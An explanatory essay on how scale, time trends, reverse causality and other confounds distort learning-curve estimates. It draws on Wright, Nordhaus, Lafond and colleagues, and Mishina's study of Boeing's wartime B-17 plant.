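# Confounds in estimating learning curves from cumulative output

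## What is a learning curve, and what can distort it?

A learning curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to cumulative output, the total number of units made so far. In most manufacturing data the cost falls as the total rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. The relation is also called an experience curve, a progress function or Wright's law, after Theodore P. Wright, the American aeronautical engineer who published it in 1936. Manufacturers use learning curves to quote prices and plan staffing, and governments use them to argue for subsidies to young technologies. Both usually treat the slope of the curve as the effect of experience. But cumulative output tends to grow alongside bigger factories, better machines, more research and the passage of time, any of which can also lower cost.

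### The formula

The standard form is a power law:

cost = a × Y^(−b)

Y is cumulative output, including the unit whose cost is in question. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, when Y is 1. The learning exponent b is a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Y from any level multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so every doubling reduces cost by the same percentage. This percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate.

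If b = 0.32, then 2^(−b) is about 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Doubling output from 8 units takes 8 more units, while doubling it from 1,000 takes 1,000 more, so the curve flattens on ordinary graph paper. On logarithmic scales it becomes a straight line, log cost = log a − b log Y. Engineers usually name a curve by the share of cost that remains after each doubling, so an "80 per cent curve" has a learning rate of 20%.

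This shape did not come from a theory of production. Mishina (1999), in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime bomber plant in Seattle, traces it to computational convenience and the good fit that followed. Critics noticed early that it implies cost will head towards zero if production goes on long enough. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, a report for the research institute RAND, examined whether the straight line described aircraft costs accurately.

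### What Wright plotted

Wright, who was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, plotted cost, or one component of it, against the sequence number of the airplane. Even after years of collecting data, he had fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow took from Wright an exponent of one third for labour hours, which means that hours fall by about 21% each time cumulative output doubles.

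Accounts differ on what the vertical axis of Wright's plot showed. Mishina describes it as the cost of the Nth airplane, while Dos Reis's *Manufacturing Progress Functions* (1977) and a 1967 thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, describe it as the average labour hours of all airplanes up to the Nth. The difference matters little for the exponent if the running average follows the power law, because the cost of the latest airplane then soon settles onto a lower line with the same exponent, at (1 − b) times the average. However, an average responds slowly to changes, so it makes an uneven production history look smoother than it was.

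Wright offered several reasons for the decline. Workers became more proficient with practice, and fewer changes disrupted their work. Setup time for machines and fixtures was spread over more airplanes. More tooling and standard procedures saved labour and let the plant use less-skilled workers. Dos Reis reports that Wright thought practice was the main cause, especially in assembly. Dos Reis also reports that Wright drew a separate curve for materials, which he explained by less waste, more efficient cutting and more economical purchasing.

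Much of that list is not learning in any ordinary sense. A firm gets a bulk discount for placing a large order, whether or not it has ever built an airplane. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, sorts Wright's explanations into three groups and finds that only one is unambiguously organisational learning. The other two fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. Mishina makes the same point by comparing Wright's causes with Adam Smith's 1776 account of a pin factory. Smith was explaining the benefits of large-scale production, and his causes match Wright's almost item for item: the worker's dexterity, the time saved by not switching tasks, and machinery.

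Wright's use of cumulative output was something of an accident. Monthly output was hard to measure because airplanes took a long time to build and customers ordered few of them, so numbering the airplanes was the practical choice. Mishina thinks Wright may well have been indifferent between the two measures. Thompson notes that Wright was careful not to describe his results as a learning curve.

### How the curve came to stand for learning

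Hirschmann (1964) was less careful, telling managers in *Profit from the Learning Curve* that the curve was "an underlying natural characteristic of organized activity". His best evidence was that slopes varied with the kind of work. An 80 per cent curve was common where hand assembly made up three quarters of the direct labour, as in airframes. Where hand assembly made up half, the figure was about 85 per cent, and where it made up a quarter, about 90 per cent. Hirschmann explained this by saying that people learn and machines do not. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if new jigs and fixtures saved the most labour where there was the most hand labour to save. He also counted technological progress as a kind of learning, which makes his claim very hard to test, because almost any cost reduction then confirms it.

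Bruce Henderson of the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, went further in 1968. The older curve covered only direct labour, but his "experience curve" included research, advertising, overhead and all other costs of getting a product to the customer, according to StrategyU's *The experience curve*. He said these costs fell by 20–30% with each doubling, without limit. This became a basis for business strategy, because the firm with the largest market share would have the most experience and therefore the lowest costs. In economics, similar findings from other industries encouraged the idea that people learn to make a product by making more of it. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes the same reasoning in public policy, where advocates of large-scale support for an industry argue that extra production will push it down its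 learning curve until it can compete. Their argument requires that the extra production itself lowers costs, since otherwise the subsidy buys only the extra units.

Cumulative output could plausibly measure experience, such as the practice workers have had or the feedback engineers have received from the shop floor, but little direct evidence connects the curve to either. Thompson calls the relation between cost and cumulative output one of the best-documented regularities in economics, yet concludes that the evidence does not adequately support converting it into an organisational learning curve. His earlier survey, *Learning by Doing* (2010), covers passive learning, meaning improvement that comes as a by-product of production. He found that productivity growth always reached a limit when passive learning was the dominant factor, and that other factors were generally at work when growth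 was sustained. Passive learning is therefore a poor explanation for Henderson's decline without limit.

### Hours, costs and prices

Learning curves also differ in what they measure. Labour hours per unit come closest to measuring how Wright's workers improved, but they leave out machines and materials, so a plant that replaces workers with equipment shows a steep curve even if its total cost barely changes. Unit cost covers all inputs, but it depends on accounting rules that allocate overheads rather arbitrarily. Price is the easiest to find, but it reflects production least directly because it also includes the seller's profit margin.

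The choice of cost measure can greatly change the estimated learning rate. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 142,837 direct labour hours for each B-17 bomber airframe it delivered in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina fits a conventional learning curve to the monthly figures and gets a learning rate of 27.9%. Over the whole run, the price the government paid fell 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824. Boeing built 6,847 of these production models, nearly thirteen doublings from the first, so the first and last prices imply a learning rate of only about 4%. The two rates differ because materials dominated the airplane's total cost and the later bombers were much better. Applying the 27.9% rate to the price would have greatly overstated how far it fell.

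What a learning curve measures also depends on whether the data cover a plant, a firm or an industry. A plant's curve describes one group of people and machines. A firm's curve averages over its plants, so the firm's average cost can fall when it moves work to its cheapest plant, even if nobody learns anything. An industry's curve is even less closely tied to what any one group has learned. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives the example of solar panels, whose cost has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the number installed. Calling that learning by doing assumes that one manufacturer's experience reaches the others.

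### Estimating the slope

Researchers usually estimate b by regression, which finds the line passing closest to the data points. The slope of that line, called the regression coefficient, is the change in log cost that goes with an increase of one in log cumulative output. For the B-17, the coefficient is −0.472, so b = 0.472. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance from sample to sample, is 0.023. A range of two standard errors either side of the estimate puts the learning rate between roughly 26% and 30%.

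The estimate looks precise, and the line accounts for about 92% of the variation in log hours. But neither the standard error nor the 92% shows whether experience caused the decline. The standard error covers only chance variation, and it does so imperfectly here because the usual formula assumes that each month's deviation from the line is independent, while Mishina finds that deviations in nearby months are correlated.

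With data on several plants, researchers often add plant fixed effects, which give each plant its own constant a, so the estimate of b rests on changes within plants over time. Without them, a plant that always had low costs and has also made the most units would steepen the estimated curve, even though its low costs did not come from learning. Year fixed effects remove anything that affects all plants at once, such as a general rise in wages. Plant fixed effects cannot remove changes within a plant as it produces, such as the arrival of new machinery.

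### How another cause gets into the slope

Suppose cost depends on experience and on one other thing, Z, which might be the size of the plant:

cost = a × Y^(−b) × Z^(−c)

Here c is the effect of Z on cost. Suppose also that Z grows along with cumulative output, in proportion to Y^d, so that d measures how closely the two move together. A researcher who leaves Z out and fits the ordinary learning curve will find

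estimated b = true b + c × d

This is omitted-variable bias. Leaving out a factor adds its effect to the coefficient of whatever variable moves with it. The bias disappears only if the factor has no effect on cost (c = 0) or does not move with output (d = 0). Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

A rule of thumb from oil refining shows how large this distortion can be. Hirschmann notes that a plant with twice the capacity may cost only about 1.6 times as much to build, so the cost per barrel of capacity falls with size at an exponent of 0.3. If no one in an industry learns anything, but plant size doubles whenever cumulative output doubles, then b = 0, c = 0.3 and d = 1. The estimated exponent is 0.3 and the apparent learning rate is 19%, close to the classic 80% curve.

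Researchers can correct for Z by measuring it and including it in the regression, provided Z and Y sometimes move separately. If the two always rise in step, researchers can estimate only the sum b + c × d, and no technique can separate its two terms. Lafond and colleagues point out that when factors move nearly in step, a condition called collinearity, standard errors become very large and the coefficients vary widely from one specification to another.

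The main confounds, things other than experience that move with cumulative output and also change cost, are these:

- Economies of scale lower unit cost when a plant makes more per month, and plants with growing totals have usually been raising their monthly output too.
- Capital deepening gives each worker more or better equipment, as Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found at a large American wartime shipyard.
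- Product quality may change, so that a later unit is cheaper because it is worse, or costs as much as before because it is better.
- Input prices can bend the curve either way: Hirschmann found an 80 per cent curve for building refinery cracking units in constant dollars and a 94 per cent curve in the dollars actually paid.
- Research and development lowers costs through deliberate spending, which often grows as sales do.
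- A time trend brings improvements from elsewhere in the economy each year, however much of the product anyone makes.
- Reverse causality arises when lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales, and so raise cumulative output.
- Survivor selection removes the firms and technologies whose costs failed to fall, leaving a sample of successes.

Most of these confounds raise the estimate, though rising input prices and improving quality lower it. In *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2009) expects the net bias to be generally upward.

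A biased curve can still forecast well. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reported that when researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT compared several mathematical laws for the cost of technologies, Wright's was the most accurate. Such a forecast only requires that scale, research and other confounding factors keep changing with output as they did before. It becomes unreliable when output grows in a new way and those factors don't change with it as before.

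Pooled AI learning, in which many deployed copies of a system improve from their combined experience, could be such a case. Forecasters use learning curves here because they convert an amount of experience into an amount of improvement, and copies could accumulate experience very fast. If the exponent b were 0.32, ten doublings of experience, about a thousandfold increase, would cut cost to 11% of its starting level. If half of that exponent were due to some other factor, and that factor did not grow with the number of copies, cost would fall only to 33%.

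## Can costs fall along a learning curve when nothing is learned?

They can, and the assumptions needed are quite ordinary. Clancy imagines a solar panel industry in which experience has no effect on cost at all. Research, basic science or advances in other industries cut the cost of panels by 20% every two years, however many panels the industry has made. Manufacturers pass the saving on to their customers, and every 20% cut in price doubles the amount people buy. In the two years from 1976 the industry makes 0.2 megawatts of panels, which brings its cumulative output to 0.4 megawatts. The next few years look like this:

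| Two years from | Cost per unit (1976 = 100) | Output in the period (megawatts) | Cumulative output at the end (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative output. On logarithmic scales the four rows lie on a straight line with an exponent of 0.32, the classic 80% curve. But cumulative output is rising because panels are getting cheaper, which is reverse causality. If a government had ordered twice as many panels in 1978, the cost in 1980 would still have been 64, because cost in this industry does not depend on the number of panels made.

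The result does not depend on the example's round numbers. Any steady percentage fall in cost produces a straight line if a given percentage cut in price always raises sales by the same percentage. Clancy notes that the points often lie close to a line even when buyers respond less regularly, especially in noisy data.

### Nordhaus's model

Most real industries probably learn something and also benefit from outside progress. Nordhaus built a small model to work out what slope a researcher would measure in that case. Cost depends on both the date and cumulative output:

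cost = C × e^(−ht) × Y^(−b)

C is a constant, t is time in years and b is the true learning exponent. The rate of outside progress is h, so h = 0.01 means that cost falls by about 1% a year without any learning. Nordhaus puts everything except learning into h, including research, economies of scale, new inventions and knowledge from other industries.

Suppose that output has always grown at a steady rate g. Cumulative output is then annual output divided by g, so it grows at the rate g too. The yearly rate at which cost falls, p, is the sum of outside progress and learning:

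p = h + bg

Sales depend partly on price. Nordhaus assumes that price stays in proportion to cost, so price also falls at the rate p. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Sales also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising population and income, and z is the yearly rate of this autonomous growth. Together these give

g = εp + z

The two equations form a loop, since lower cost raises sales and higher sales lower cost. Substituting the equation for g into the one for p gives p = h + b(εp + z). Collecting the terms in p gives

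p = (h + bz) / (1 − εb)

and putting this back into the equation for g gives

g = (εh + z) / (1 − εb)

A researcher who plots log cost against log cumulative output sees cost fall at the rate p while cumulative output rises at the rate g. The slope of the plot is the ratio p/g. The factor 1 − εb cancels, so the measured exponent, β, is

β = (h + bz) / (εh + z)

Nordhaus illustrates this with what he considers a typical industry. Outside progress is 1% a year (h = 0.01), autonomous demand growth is 4% a year (z = 0.04) and the elasticity is 1. If the industry learns nothing, the true exponent b is 0, but the measured exponent is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. A researcher would report a learning rate of 13% when the true rate is zero. If b is 0.25, the measured exponent is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the reported learning rate is 24% when the true rate is 16%.

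Calculating the true exponent b from the measured exponent β requires good estimates of h, ε and z, which researchers rarely have. The result is also very sensitive to these estimates. A measured exponent of 0.4 implies a true exponent of 0.25 if outside progress is 1% a year, but only 0.10 if it is 2%.

### Which way the bias runs

Subtracting b from β shows when the measured exponent is too high:

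β − b = h(1 − εb) / (εh + z)

With positive outside progress and growing demand, the bias has the same sign as 1 − εb, so it is upward when εb is below 1 and downward when εb is above 1. Nordhaus reverses this in the prose of his 2009 working paper, where he gives εb greater than 1 as the condition for an upward bias. The error does not affect his equations or numbers. In both of his examples, εb is below 1 and the bias is upward.

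The condition is easier to understand if β is rewritten as a weighted average of two slopes:

β = w × (1/ε) + (1 − w) × b, where w = εh / (εh + z)

The slope of the demand curve, 1/ε, is the percentage fall in price that goes with each 1% rise in sales. Its weight in the measured exponent, w, is larger the more outside progress expands sales relative to population and income. In Nordhaus's typical industry w is 0.2, so the measured exponent is an average that gives 1/ε a weight of one fifth and the true learning exponent b a weight of four fifths. Clancy's industry has no autonomous growth, so w is 1 and the "learning curve" is the demand curve. A 20% price cut that doubles sales implies an elasticity of about 3.1, which makes the measured exponent 1/3.1, or 0.32. It would still be 0.32 if Clancy's manufacturers did learn a little, because b has no weight in the average.

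When εb is above 1, growth in the model accelerates instead of settling at a steady rate, because a 1% fall in cost would raise sales enough to lower cost by more than another 1%. Positive outside progress therefore always makes the measured exponent too high in any industry that grows steadily in the way Nordhaus assumes.

A learning curve can appear without learning or reverse causality. If buyers ignore price, ε is 0 and the measured exponent becomes b + h/z. An industry whose sales grow only because the population grows, and whose costs fall only because its suppliers improve, will still appear to have a learning curve. With Nordhaus's other numbers unchanged and no true learning, the measured exponent would be 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2 he finds when buyers respond to price. The exponent is lower when they respond because falling prices make output grow faster, which spreads the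 same fall in cost over more doublings.

Outside forces can also raise costs, for instance when materials become more expensive. Then h is negative and the measured exponent is too low. Real data also contain irregular shocks that the model leaves out, so the direction of the error in a particular industry is less certain than the algebra implies. *Bending The Learning Curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) estimated learning rates with a method designed to withstand reverse causality, and concluded that the rate should be revised down for wind power and possibly up for solar panels.

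### Nordhaus's tests on American data

Nordhaus checked how much the choice of model matters in practice, beginning with the American nonfarm business sector from 1948 to 2007. He measured progress by multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. He calculated cumulative output from 1800, assuming growth of 3.9% a year before official figures begin in 1929.

Nordhaus's regression on time alone showed productivity rising by about 1% a year. Using cumulative output alone, he estimated a believable learning exponent of 0.278, which means that costs fall by about 18% with every doubling of cumulative output. Both estimates had small standard errors. But when he put both variables into the same regression, the exponent jumped to 2.149, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with every doubling. Cumulative output was growing by almost 4% a year, so an exponent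 that large implies that learning alone raised productivity by about 8% a year. Since productivity actually grew by about 1% a year, everything other than learning would have had to lower it by about 7% a year, which is implausible for the postwar United States.

The other test covered 34 industries, using data from 1947 or 1959 to 2007. Nordhaus chose industries with well-measured output and prices, and used each product's price relative to average hourly earnings to measure the fall in its cost. He regarded exponents between 0 and 0.5 as plausible, or learning rates of up to 29%. With no allowance for outside progress, only 4 of the 34 industries had exponents in that range. The median exponent was 1.16. The largest was 10.1, which would mean that costs fall by 99.9% with each doubling of cumulative output.

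He then re-estimated the exponents with a time trend to capture outside progress. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.009, so an industry's exponent without the trend was essentially useless for predicting its exponent with it. A standard correction for errors that persist from one year to the next changed the exponents again.

The test covers very broad industries, such as farms, retail trade and trucking. Few people would expect a single learning curve to describe any of them, so the test is a weak guide to what happens inside one factory. It is more relevant to the industry-wide curves that energy modellers use, and Nordhaus argues that his data have an advantage there because government statisticians prepared the output and price figures with great care.

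### Why adding a time trend seldom helps

Adding a time trend to the regression can solve the problem only if experience and time are not closely correlated, and they usually are.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, credit Sahal with pointing out the underlying difficulty in 1979. Suppose that cost falls by the same percentage every year, at a rate μ, and that cumulative output grows by the same percentage every year, at a rate r:

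cost = A × e^(−μt) and Y = B × e^(rt)

The second equation gives the date at which cumulative output reaches any level Y. Using it to replace t in the first gives

cost = A × (Y/B)^(−μ/r)

This is a learning curve with an exponent of μ/r, whatever caused the costs to fall. Nagy and colleagues tested Sahal's point on 62 technologies. Cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents they estimated directly were close to the ratio of the two growth rates.

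Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found the same in a later study of 51 products and technologies, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* For example, the cost of solar panels fell at 0.121 a year while their cumulative output grew at 0.318. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, the same as the exponent that Lafond and colleagues estimated directly.

Because the exponent depends heavily on r, products whose costs fall at the same yearly rate can have very different learning rates. In the same data, the costs of isopropyl alcohol and of wind turbines both fell by just under 4% a year, while cumulative output grew by about 2% a year for the alcohol and about 43% a year for the turbines. The estimated exponents are 1.677 and 0.071, which imply learning rates of 69% and 5%. It is hard to believe that makers of a common solvent learned so much more from each doubling than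 makers of wind turbines did. It seems more likely that the alcohol's costs fell for other reasons while its cumulative output barely grew. At its average growth rate, that output would take about 30 years to double, and the data cover only nine.

When cumulative output grows at a constant rate, its logarithm is perfectly collinear with time, so a regression can recover only the total yearly decline, h + bg. Suppose that cost falls by 4% a year while cumulative output grows by 10%. An exponent of 0.4 with no outside progress fits the data perfectly, but so does an exponent of 0.2 with outside progress of 2% a year, or no learning with outside progress of 4%. In real data the growth rate varies a little, so the regression does produce separate estimates, but they depend on small deviations from the trend.

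The wobbles are small because cumulative output is a sum. Take a plant that has made 1,000 units and usually makes 100 a year. If a strike halves production, the year's output falls by 50%, but cumulative output reaches 1,050 instead of 1,100, a difference of less than 5%. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If annual output grows at an average rate g, and its growth rate varies from year to year with variance σ², the growth rate of cumulative output has a variance of about

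σ² × tanh(g/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and tanh(g/2) is almost equal to g/2 when g is small. At 10% growth, about 5% of the variance remains, so a typical fluctuation is less than a quarter of its original size. For beer, one of the 51 products, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 9.1 percentage points for output and 1.6 for cumulative output.

Lafond and colleagues' study of wartime production describes several cases in which other researchers met this problem. When Papineau added a time trend to data on renewable energy in different countries, the estimated effect of experience dropped sharply. Söderholm and Sundqvist saw similar drops in some of their regressions, but not in those that also included research spending, where the trend mostly absorbed the effect of research and the effect of experience stayed fairly stable. For defects at a car plant, Levitt, List and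 Syverson found that weekly data gave experience and time opposite signs, while a larger set of daily data did not. So a time trend can work with enough observations, but most series on technology costs have one observation a year and run for only a decade or two.

### When departures from the trend mislead as well

A break in an industry's output trend does not necessarily help identify learning, because a change in cost may have caused the break. Thompson (2012) simulated an industry in which cost depends only on time and on random disturbances that persist from one period to the next. Demand is elastic, so lower prices increase sales. Lafond and colleagues report that learning-curve regressions on such data produce an apparent effect of experience on cost, even though there is none.

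A lucky fall in cost can raise sales if it lasts long enough. Suppose a cheap new supplier keeps a firm's costs 10% below trend for three years. The firm sells more, so its cumulative output rises above trend while its costs are still low. Even after a researcher removes the trend, the extra output will appear to have lowered the cost.

The simulation supports Thompson's view that the many published curves are not enough to establish organisational learning. If an industry that learns nothing can produce the curve, more curves of the same kind add very little evidence. Better evidence requires output to change for reasons unrelated to cost, as when the Second World War brought huge military orders.

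There is also some evidence that costs can fall steadily when experience does not grow steadily. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and co-authors of technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. Costs therefore did not follow the straight line of the learning curve. But patents are a rather loose proxy for production experience, so this is only modest evidence against learning.

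### Forecasts from experience and from the calendar

Forecasting is another way to compare the two explanations. If experience drives cost, a forecaster who knows future output should do better than one who knows only the date. Researchers usually compare Wright's law with a time-based model called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation about steady progress in computer chips. They choose a past date, fit each model to the data available then, and compare its forecasts with what happened.

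Nagy and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT ranked Wright's law first in their comparison, with Moore's law close behind. They also tried Nordhaus's model, which combines experience and time, but dropped it because it fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent errors on later data. We would expect this pattern if the model's split between the effects of experience and time was more or less arbitrary.

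Lafond and colleagues fitted Wright's law and Moore's law to six years of data at a time and made forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They supplied Wright's law with the true future values of cumulative output, which no real forecaster would have, but it did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two models usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For solar panels, the models forecast nearly identical yearly declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213 on the logarithmic scale.

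Alberth's 2008 study found the experience curve far better than a time trend. Alberth used different data and made forecasts for a given number of doublings, while Lafond and colleagues made them for a given number of years, so the two results are hard to compare. The larger data sets come mostly from published experience curves and may include too many tidy ones. Even so, Moore's law did almost as well as Wright's law on technologies that researchers had chosen as examples of Wright's law.

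Cumulative output and time also explain rocket launch costs almost equally well. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, compiled the costs of more than 4,400 launches between 1960 and 2025. Cumulative payload accounts for 79% of the variation in the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit, and a simple time trend accounts for 74%. The experience curve implies a learning rate of 21%, but the rate fell to about 6% when Terzi and Nicoli added fixed effects for each year and each family of related rockets. These remove progress common to all rockets and the effect of moving payloads to cheaper ones. The 6% may still include the effect of research on a particular rocket, but it is probably much closer to what people learn by launching the same design repeatedly.

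Terzi and Nicoli still base their cost forecasts on the industry-wide curve, which is reasonable because forecasting what a launch will cost in 2030 doesn't require knowing how much of the decline comes from practice. In Nordhaus's example with a true exponent of 0.25, the measured exponent of 0.4 predicts cost perfectly as long as outside progress and demand growth continue at the same rates.

The forecast goes wrong when somebody changes output on purpose. If a government's orders double the same industry's cumulative output almost at once, cost will fall by 16% rather than the 24% that the measured curve implies. In Clancy's industry, the same doubling will not lower cost at all. Nagy and colleagues make a similar point about a sudden acceleration in solar production, where Wright's law implies that cost will fall faster and Moore's law implies that it will keep falling at the same rate.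 They could not say which law was correct because their data on 62 technologies included too few departures from exponential growth in production.

Nordhaus was mainly worried about computer models of energy and climate policy that select technologies by comparing their costs. In a model with learning, making one more unit today lowers the cost of every later unit, so the model subtracts the value of those future savings from the unit's current cost. Nordhaus calculated that, with a learning exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% a year, this deduction is between 39% and 51% of the current cost, depending on how fast output grows. A researcher would also measure an exponent of 0.2 in Nordhaus's typical industry if no learning took place. In that case, the model would put the technology's cost at roughly half its true level, and its results would favor building more of it now for future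 savings that would not occur.

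## Can experience be separated from economies of scale?

A growing plant usually makes more each month than the month before, so its monthly and cumulative output rise together. Either could lower its unit costs, since a plant that makes more per month can divide the work more finely and spread its fixed costs over more units, regardless of its experience.

Suppose that experience has no effect, and that cost depends only on monthly output, X, with an elasticity of −0.2:

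cost = C × X^(−0.2)

Suppose also that output has always doubled every month. That is unrealistically fast, but it makes cumulative output, Y, exactly twice monthly output. Substituting Y/2 for X gives

cost = C × (Y/2)^(−0.2)

A researcher who regresses cost on cumulative output alone will also find an elasticity of −0.2 and report a 13% learning rate, even though no learning has occurred at the plant. Slower exponential growth changes the constant but not the exponent.

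The two explanations give different predictions once output falls. In this table, the plant cuts production in the fifth month:

| Month | Monthly output | Cumulative output | Cost if only monthly output matters | Cost if only cumulative output matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 87 | 87 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 76 | 76 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,600 | 66 | 66 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,700 | 100 | 65 |

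Cost goes straight back to 100 if only monthly output matters, while the plant keeps its savings if only cumulative output matters. But Mishina points out that output mostly rises in the data behind learning-curve studies, so the data rarely include a drop like the one in the fifth month.

### Boeing's B-17 plant

At Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, monthly B-17 output fell during 1944 while cumulative output kept rising. Deliveries of the production model rose from 5 in September 1941 to 362 in March 1944. Boeing then began converting the plant to a newer bomber, the B-29, and B-17 deliveries fell to 100 in December 1944. Direct labour hours per airframe, including subcontractors' hours, had fallen almost 90% to 15,316 by August 1944, but rose to 21,357 by December.

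Mishina had figures for these 40 months, mainly from a study that the army's Air Materiel Command made in 1946. The simple learning curve he fitted to them, with its learning rate of 27.9%, cannot predict the rise in hours at the end, because cumulative output never falls. He therefore tried regressions with other variables as well:

- Monthly output (X) is the number of airframes delivered that month.

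- Record output (Z) is the highest monthly output the plant has reached so far.
- Capital per hour (k) is the estimated value of the plant's productive capital divided by all the direct labour hours for that month's airframes.

Mishina measures new experience, or "learning by stretching", by a plant's record output. He reasons that a plant has to reorganise to beat its record, and that it keeps the new organisation even if output later drops. If a plant that has already made 200 airframes in a month makes 200 more the next month, its cumulative output (Y) rises but its record output (Z) stays the same.

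These are the exponents from four of his regressions, again written as positive numbers.

| Variables included | Cumulative output (Y) | Monthly output (X) | Record output (Z) | Capital per hour (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y only | 0.472 | | | |
| Y, X and k | 0.291 | 0.371 | | 0.488 |
| Z, X and k | | 0.285 | 0.530 | 0.567 |
| Y, Z, X and k | 0.052 | 0.292 | 0.444 | 0.547 |

Controlling for monthly output and equipment reduces the exponent on cumulative output from 0.472 to 0.291, and the learning rate from 27.9% to about 18%. About three fifths of the original exponent remains after this ordinary correction for scale. The exponent nearly disappears only when the regression also includes record output, which reduces it to 0.052 with a standard error of 0.065. A range of two standard errors either side runs from a 6% rise in hours per doubling of cumulative output to a 12% fall. The data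 therefore don't clearly show that repetition saved labour, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

The regressions fit about equally well, so fit is little help in choosing between them. With monthly output and capital per hour included, cumulative output accounts for 96.9% of the variation in log hours, record output for 97.8% and elapsed time for 98.1%. Mishina looked instead at the pattern of errors. The regressions with cumulative output or time kept predicting too few hours whenever hours stopped falling, because both variables keep growing even then. Record output stays flat during a cutback, and its regression left errors that looked more random. A standard test for errors that persist from month to month was inconclusive for that regression, but correcting for such errors hardly changed the exponent on record output.

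Monthly output and capital per hour alone don't explain the hours the plant needed either. The plant needed fewer hours at a given monthly output after production peaked than before, which economies of scale can't explain. Mishina therefore concludes that the plant did learn, but only when it pushed production to a new high.

### How the plant saved labour

The plant's history rules out several simpler explanations. The B-17 did not become easier to build. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the production model, mostly in response to requests from the battlefield, and kept adding armament. The workers did not become more skilled either. Experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and the number of women employed rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. Most of these women had held a factory job for only a year or two when the plant reached its best performance.

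New equipment explains little of the later decline. Boeing had made 69% of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1941 and 96% by the end of 1942. The plant had a planned capacity of 75 airframes a month but eventually built almost five times that many in the same main building.

It could do this only by moving airframes through the building faster. The average time an airframe spent there fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. Managers split the airframe into smaller subassemblies so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. Templates and clearer procedures produced parts that fitted together more reliably. The better fit saved a lot of labour because assembly took about 80% of direct hours, and much of that went on rework. Timing also became tighter. Overhead cranes carried the large pieces, and a finished fuselage section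 could not move on until the next area had a free jig to hold it.

Mishina concludes that the managers who coordinated the work did most of the learning. The data cover only direct labour, so they leave out these managers' hours. In a comment printed with the chapter, the economist Ross Thomson suggests that managerial labour may have grown faster than output. If it did, total labour per airframe fell by less than direct labour per airframe.

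Ross Thomson also thinks stretching explains the later productivity growth better than the early growth. Productivity grew by 14% a month until mid-1942, while mass-production equipment was still coming into use, and by 4% a month afterwards. He attributes much of the early growth to that equipment and to new procedures, and probably also to economies of scale as output approached planned capacity.

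A plant designed for large-scale production can produce a falling curve in another way. At Willow Run in Michigan, Ford built B-24 bombers with permanent steel dies and moving conveyors, and it had to fix many small technical problems before production ran properly. Mishina compares this period to friction. Hours per plane fall until the plant reaches its planned efficiency and then level off, so the early decline would look much like a learning curve.

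### Did higher output save labour, or the reverse?

Mishina argues that greater efficiency caused the large monthly output in Seattle, rather than the reverse. This argument supports his case that economies of scale did not drive the improvement, but it makes his regressions harder to interpret because they treat monthly output and record output as causes.

Labour was scarce, and the number of direct workers stayed near 17,000 for most of the program. If a plant has a fixed number of labour hours each month, halving the hours per airframe doubles monthly output. An improvement from any source therefore raises monthly output and often sets a new record. A regression would find a strong link between hours and record output even if managers learned nothing from setting records. Ross Thomson similarly objects that managers may learn first, and that their learning may then produce both the higher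 output and the lower hours.

Capital per hour has a related flaw. Labour hours are its denominator, so a month with unusually many hours per airframe will automatically have low capital per hour. Part of the regression's estimated effect of equipment may come from this arithmetic.

A test across many plants avoids some of these problems. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, used wartime data from 61 American aircraft plants. He found clear signs of reverse causality in conventional learning regressions, because the government tended to order from the plants it expected to deliver fastest. To avoid this, he used changes in demand caused by military strategy. If the forces wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. He measured this demand by the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of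 aircraft.

Ilzetzki found that a 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. The gains in the following year were 60–100% larger in plants that had been using their capacity more heavily at the start of the war. Those plants were also more likely to adopt production-line methods and pass work to outside suppliers when demand rose. These results are good support for Mishina's idea that pressure on capacity leads plants to find better methods, but they don't show how much of the gain came from experience, because higher demand raises both monthly and cumulative output.

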